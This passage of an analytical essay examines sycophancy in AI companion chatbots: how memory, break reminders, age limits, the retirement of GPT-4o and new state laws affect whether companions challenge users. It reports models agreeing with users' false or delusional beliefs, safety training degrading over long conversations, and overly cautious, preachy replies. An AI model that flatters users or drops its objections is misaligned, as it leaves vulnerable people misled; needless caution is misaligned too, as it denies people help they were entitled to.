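The summaries were about as short as a memory system's usual notes, so extra text doesn't explain the improvement. They more likely helped because they preserved the chatbot's objections. However, each conversation had at most four messages from each side. The summaries also had no way to reconcile new information with old, which would become a problem for a companion within weeks. The paper therefore predicts that they will get worse as histories lengthen and claims start to contradict one another.

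Removing false memories wouldn't be enough to prevent sycophancy. *MemAdapter* (2026) argues that accurate memories can also induce it, and that the same memory should be given different weight in different contexts. An accurate memory that a user often argues with her sister may be useful when she is planning a family holiday, but it could also lead a companion to blame the sister for a quarrel it knows little about.

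### Letting users control what a companion brings up

Users' complaints about companions' memory are mostly about timing and accuracy. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI characters and companions, eight of them specifically about memory. One user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if they were okay, because they had been in a low mood two days before. Another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored.

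Guo and colleagues used these interviews to write a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each remembered item, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether this is the right moment, and how much can be concluded from it. The model can then ignore the item, use it silently, mention it, or ask the user before using it.

Five models answered 80 invented scenarios with and without these instructions. Two LLM judges preferred the Reconsider replies, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. A smaller test with two models compared the full instructions with a version that kept the general advice on conversation but dropped the memory rules. The margins shrank to about 6 and 8 points, which suggests that the general advice may have produced much of the original advantage. Each scenario was a single message, no companion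 users rated the replies, and the study didn't measure sycophancy.

Some of these controls could still help preserve challenge. One check is an instruction not to treat a single bad night as a personality trait, which should make the model less likely to build a fixed story about the user and then agree with it. User corrections could also help. In *Recalling Too Well*, Mem0's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had accepted the chatbot's criticism in the earlier chat. But a user who still believes that Mia hates her has no reason to correct a memory entry that records this belief.

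Reconsider can also prevent a challenge by treating any topic the user has closed as off limits, even for hints. If a user has told her companion never to mention her former friends, it can't point out that she has accused all five of the same thing.

### OpenAI's work on long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

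Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations, but didn't say how long these were. The chart for this result covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions. A model can refuse such a request and still agree with a user who says nobody would miss them. OpenAI had also trained the model to avoid affirming delusional beliefs and to encourage relationships with people, and had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

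In May 2026, OpenAI addressed warning signs spread across several chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are supposed to make ChatGPT more cautious, unlike most stored profiles, which help a chatbot suit its user.

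OpenAI reports that its changes increased safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

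In ordinary chats, testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to do little harm there. Users do have to accept that the company keeps notes about some of their worst moments. The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. None of these three announcements reports how often ChatGPT disagrees with ordinary mistaken beliefs early and late in a conversation.

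### Breaks and age limits

On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) tells users that they have "been chatting a while" and asks whether this is a good time to stop, with "Keep chatting" as one of two buttons.

A break gives the user a chance to sleep or to phone Mia. It doesn't change the context, so a user who returns to the conversation an hour later finds the same chatbot with the same history. The announcement includes no evidence on how many people take a break or what happens afterwards. The user can dismiss the reminder with one click, so it may achieve little.

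Character.AI imposed a much stricter limit on minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, and that until then it would limit them to two hours a day, with the limit falling over time. The ban protects teenagers from agreeable companions by removing their access to these chats, so it doesn't change how often the characters challenge adults. It also depends on identifying minors correctly, and it ended relationships that some of them valued.

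### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o did worse than newer OpenAI models in several tests with deluded users, so withdrawing it probably made ChatGPT safer for such people on average. OpenAI first withdrew it in August 2025, but only temporarily. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI's stated reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered a friendly style and controls for warmth. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that 0.1% at about 100,000 people.

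Some users were very attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of a relationship with it, such as companionship, in 27%. In many of the posts, users objected to losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." After the first withdrawal, a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described having "cried all morning". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the replacements "cold" and "robotic". People who post about a loss are likely to be among the most upset, so these accounts don't show how common such distress was.

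A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Others tried to build their own copies of it using OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT. Determined users could therefore keep the more agreeable model, possibly without the app's protections.

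Users who switched to a newer model could lose that one too. OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, but removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o. A companion's users might cope better if they had longer notice and could talk to both the old and new models for a while.

The warmth controls could also bring back some of the old problem, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that just telling a model to be warm can make it less accurate. OpenAI could check this by giving ChatGPT the same opportunities to challenge a user at every warmth setting.

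### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a plan for responding to suicidal users.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the companion is not human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | When a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and always for users known to be minors |
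| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and referral to crisis services | Measures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, referral to crisis services, and publication of the protocol |
| Reminder during continuing use | At least every three hours, for everyone, that the companion isn't human | At least every three hours, for known minors, that it is AI and that they should take a break |
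| Reporting | None | Yearly from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

California also requires companies to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

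Neither law addresses sycophancy or requires a company to test whether its companion changes over a long interaction. New York's definition of an AI companion includes keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones, but the law sets no rules for how that information may affect replies. The reminders depend on continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night for a year would never reach the three-hour mark in one session. California's reports will count crisis referrals, but a companion could make every required referral and still agree with everything a user believes about her friends.

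Washington State has come closer with HB 2225, which the governor signed in March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must try to prevent their companions from using manipulative techniques with minors, including excessive praise designed to create emotional attachment or prolong use. This provision covers some sycophantic agreement, but not conversations with adults or companions that simply fail to object. The law also doesn't require companies to measure how often their companions challenge users as a relationship lengthens.

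### Objections to making companions disagree

An adult who asks for comfort may not want a company to decide that they need criticism. Whether to leave a marriage or forgive a friend depends on values that people dispute, and a company that trains its companion to object has to choose some of those values. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this paternalism by making challenge optional. It proposes that AI companies offer at least one mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly justify its objections by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

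Anderson and colleagues report no test of this proposal. They accept that defaults and labels would still steer people. Letting users choose the mode also limits whom it would reach, since a user in a delusional spiral could switch off the coach the first time it challenged the delusion. One compromise would be to let people decide, while they are well, which warning signs the companion should raise later, even if they no longer want to hear about them.

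Automatic detection would also raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in every million, indicate possible psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 88 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 2% of all other messages would raise about 20,000 false alarms per million messages, or more than 200 for every real case it caught. Shimgekar and colleagues' examples show that scores can mislead. The remark "He got himself a fat paycheck" scored 0.45, slightly higher than a message about imagining another life that felt more real than this one, which scored 0.42.

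A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the reply slightly more careful, but it is more intrusive if it moves the user to another model or sends a crisis message in the middle of a joke. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT needs work on "overly cautious or preachy responses". Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a gentle nudge and escalating only if necessary. Even clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is, and those who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

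Checking whether challenge helps people in the long run intrudes on their privacy, because someone has to ask them about their lives days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues would make such follow-ups voluntary and collect as little data as possible. However, volunteers may not be typical users.

A company that makes its companion more critical may also lose users to a more agreeable rival. This worry is realistic, since some GPT-4o users even built copies of it. A user who leaves for a less careful app could end up worse off than if the first companion had stayed a little too agreeable. But nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of bots chose a neutral or challenging one, so companies could offer one without abandoning the market. A legal minimum for all companies would reduce the advantage of being the most agreeable, though people could still run an open-weight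 model on their own computers.
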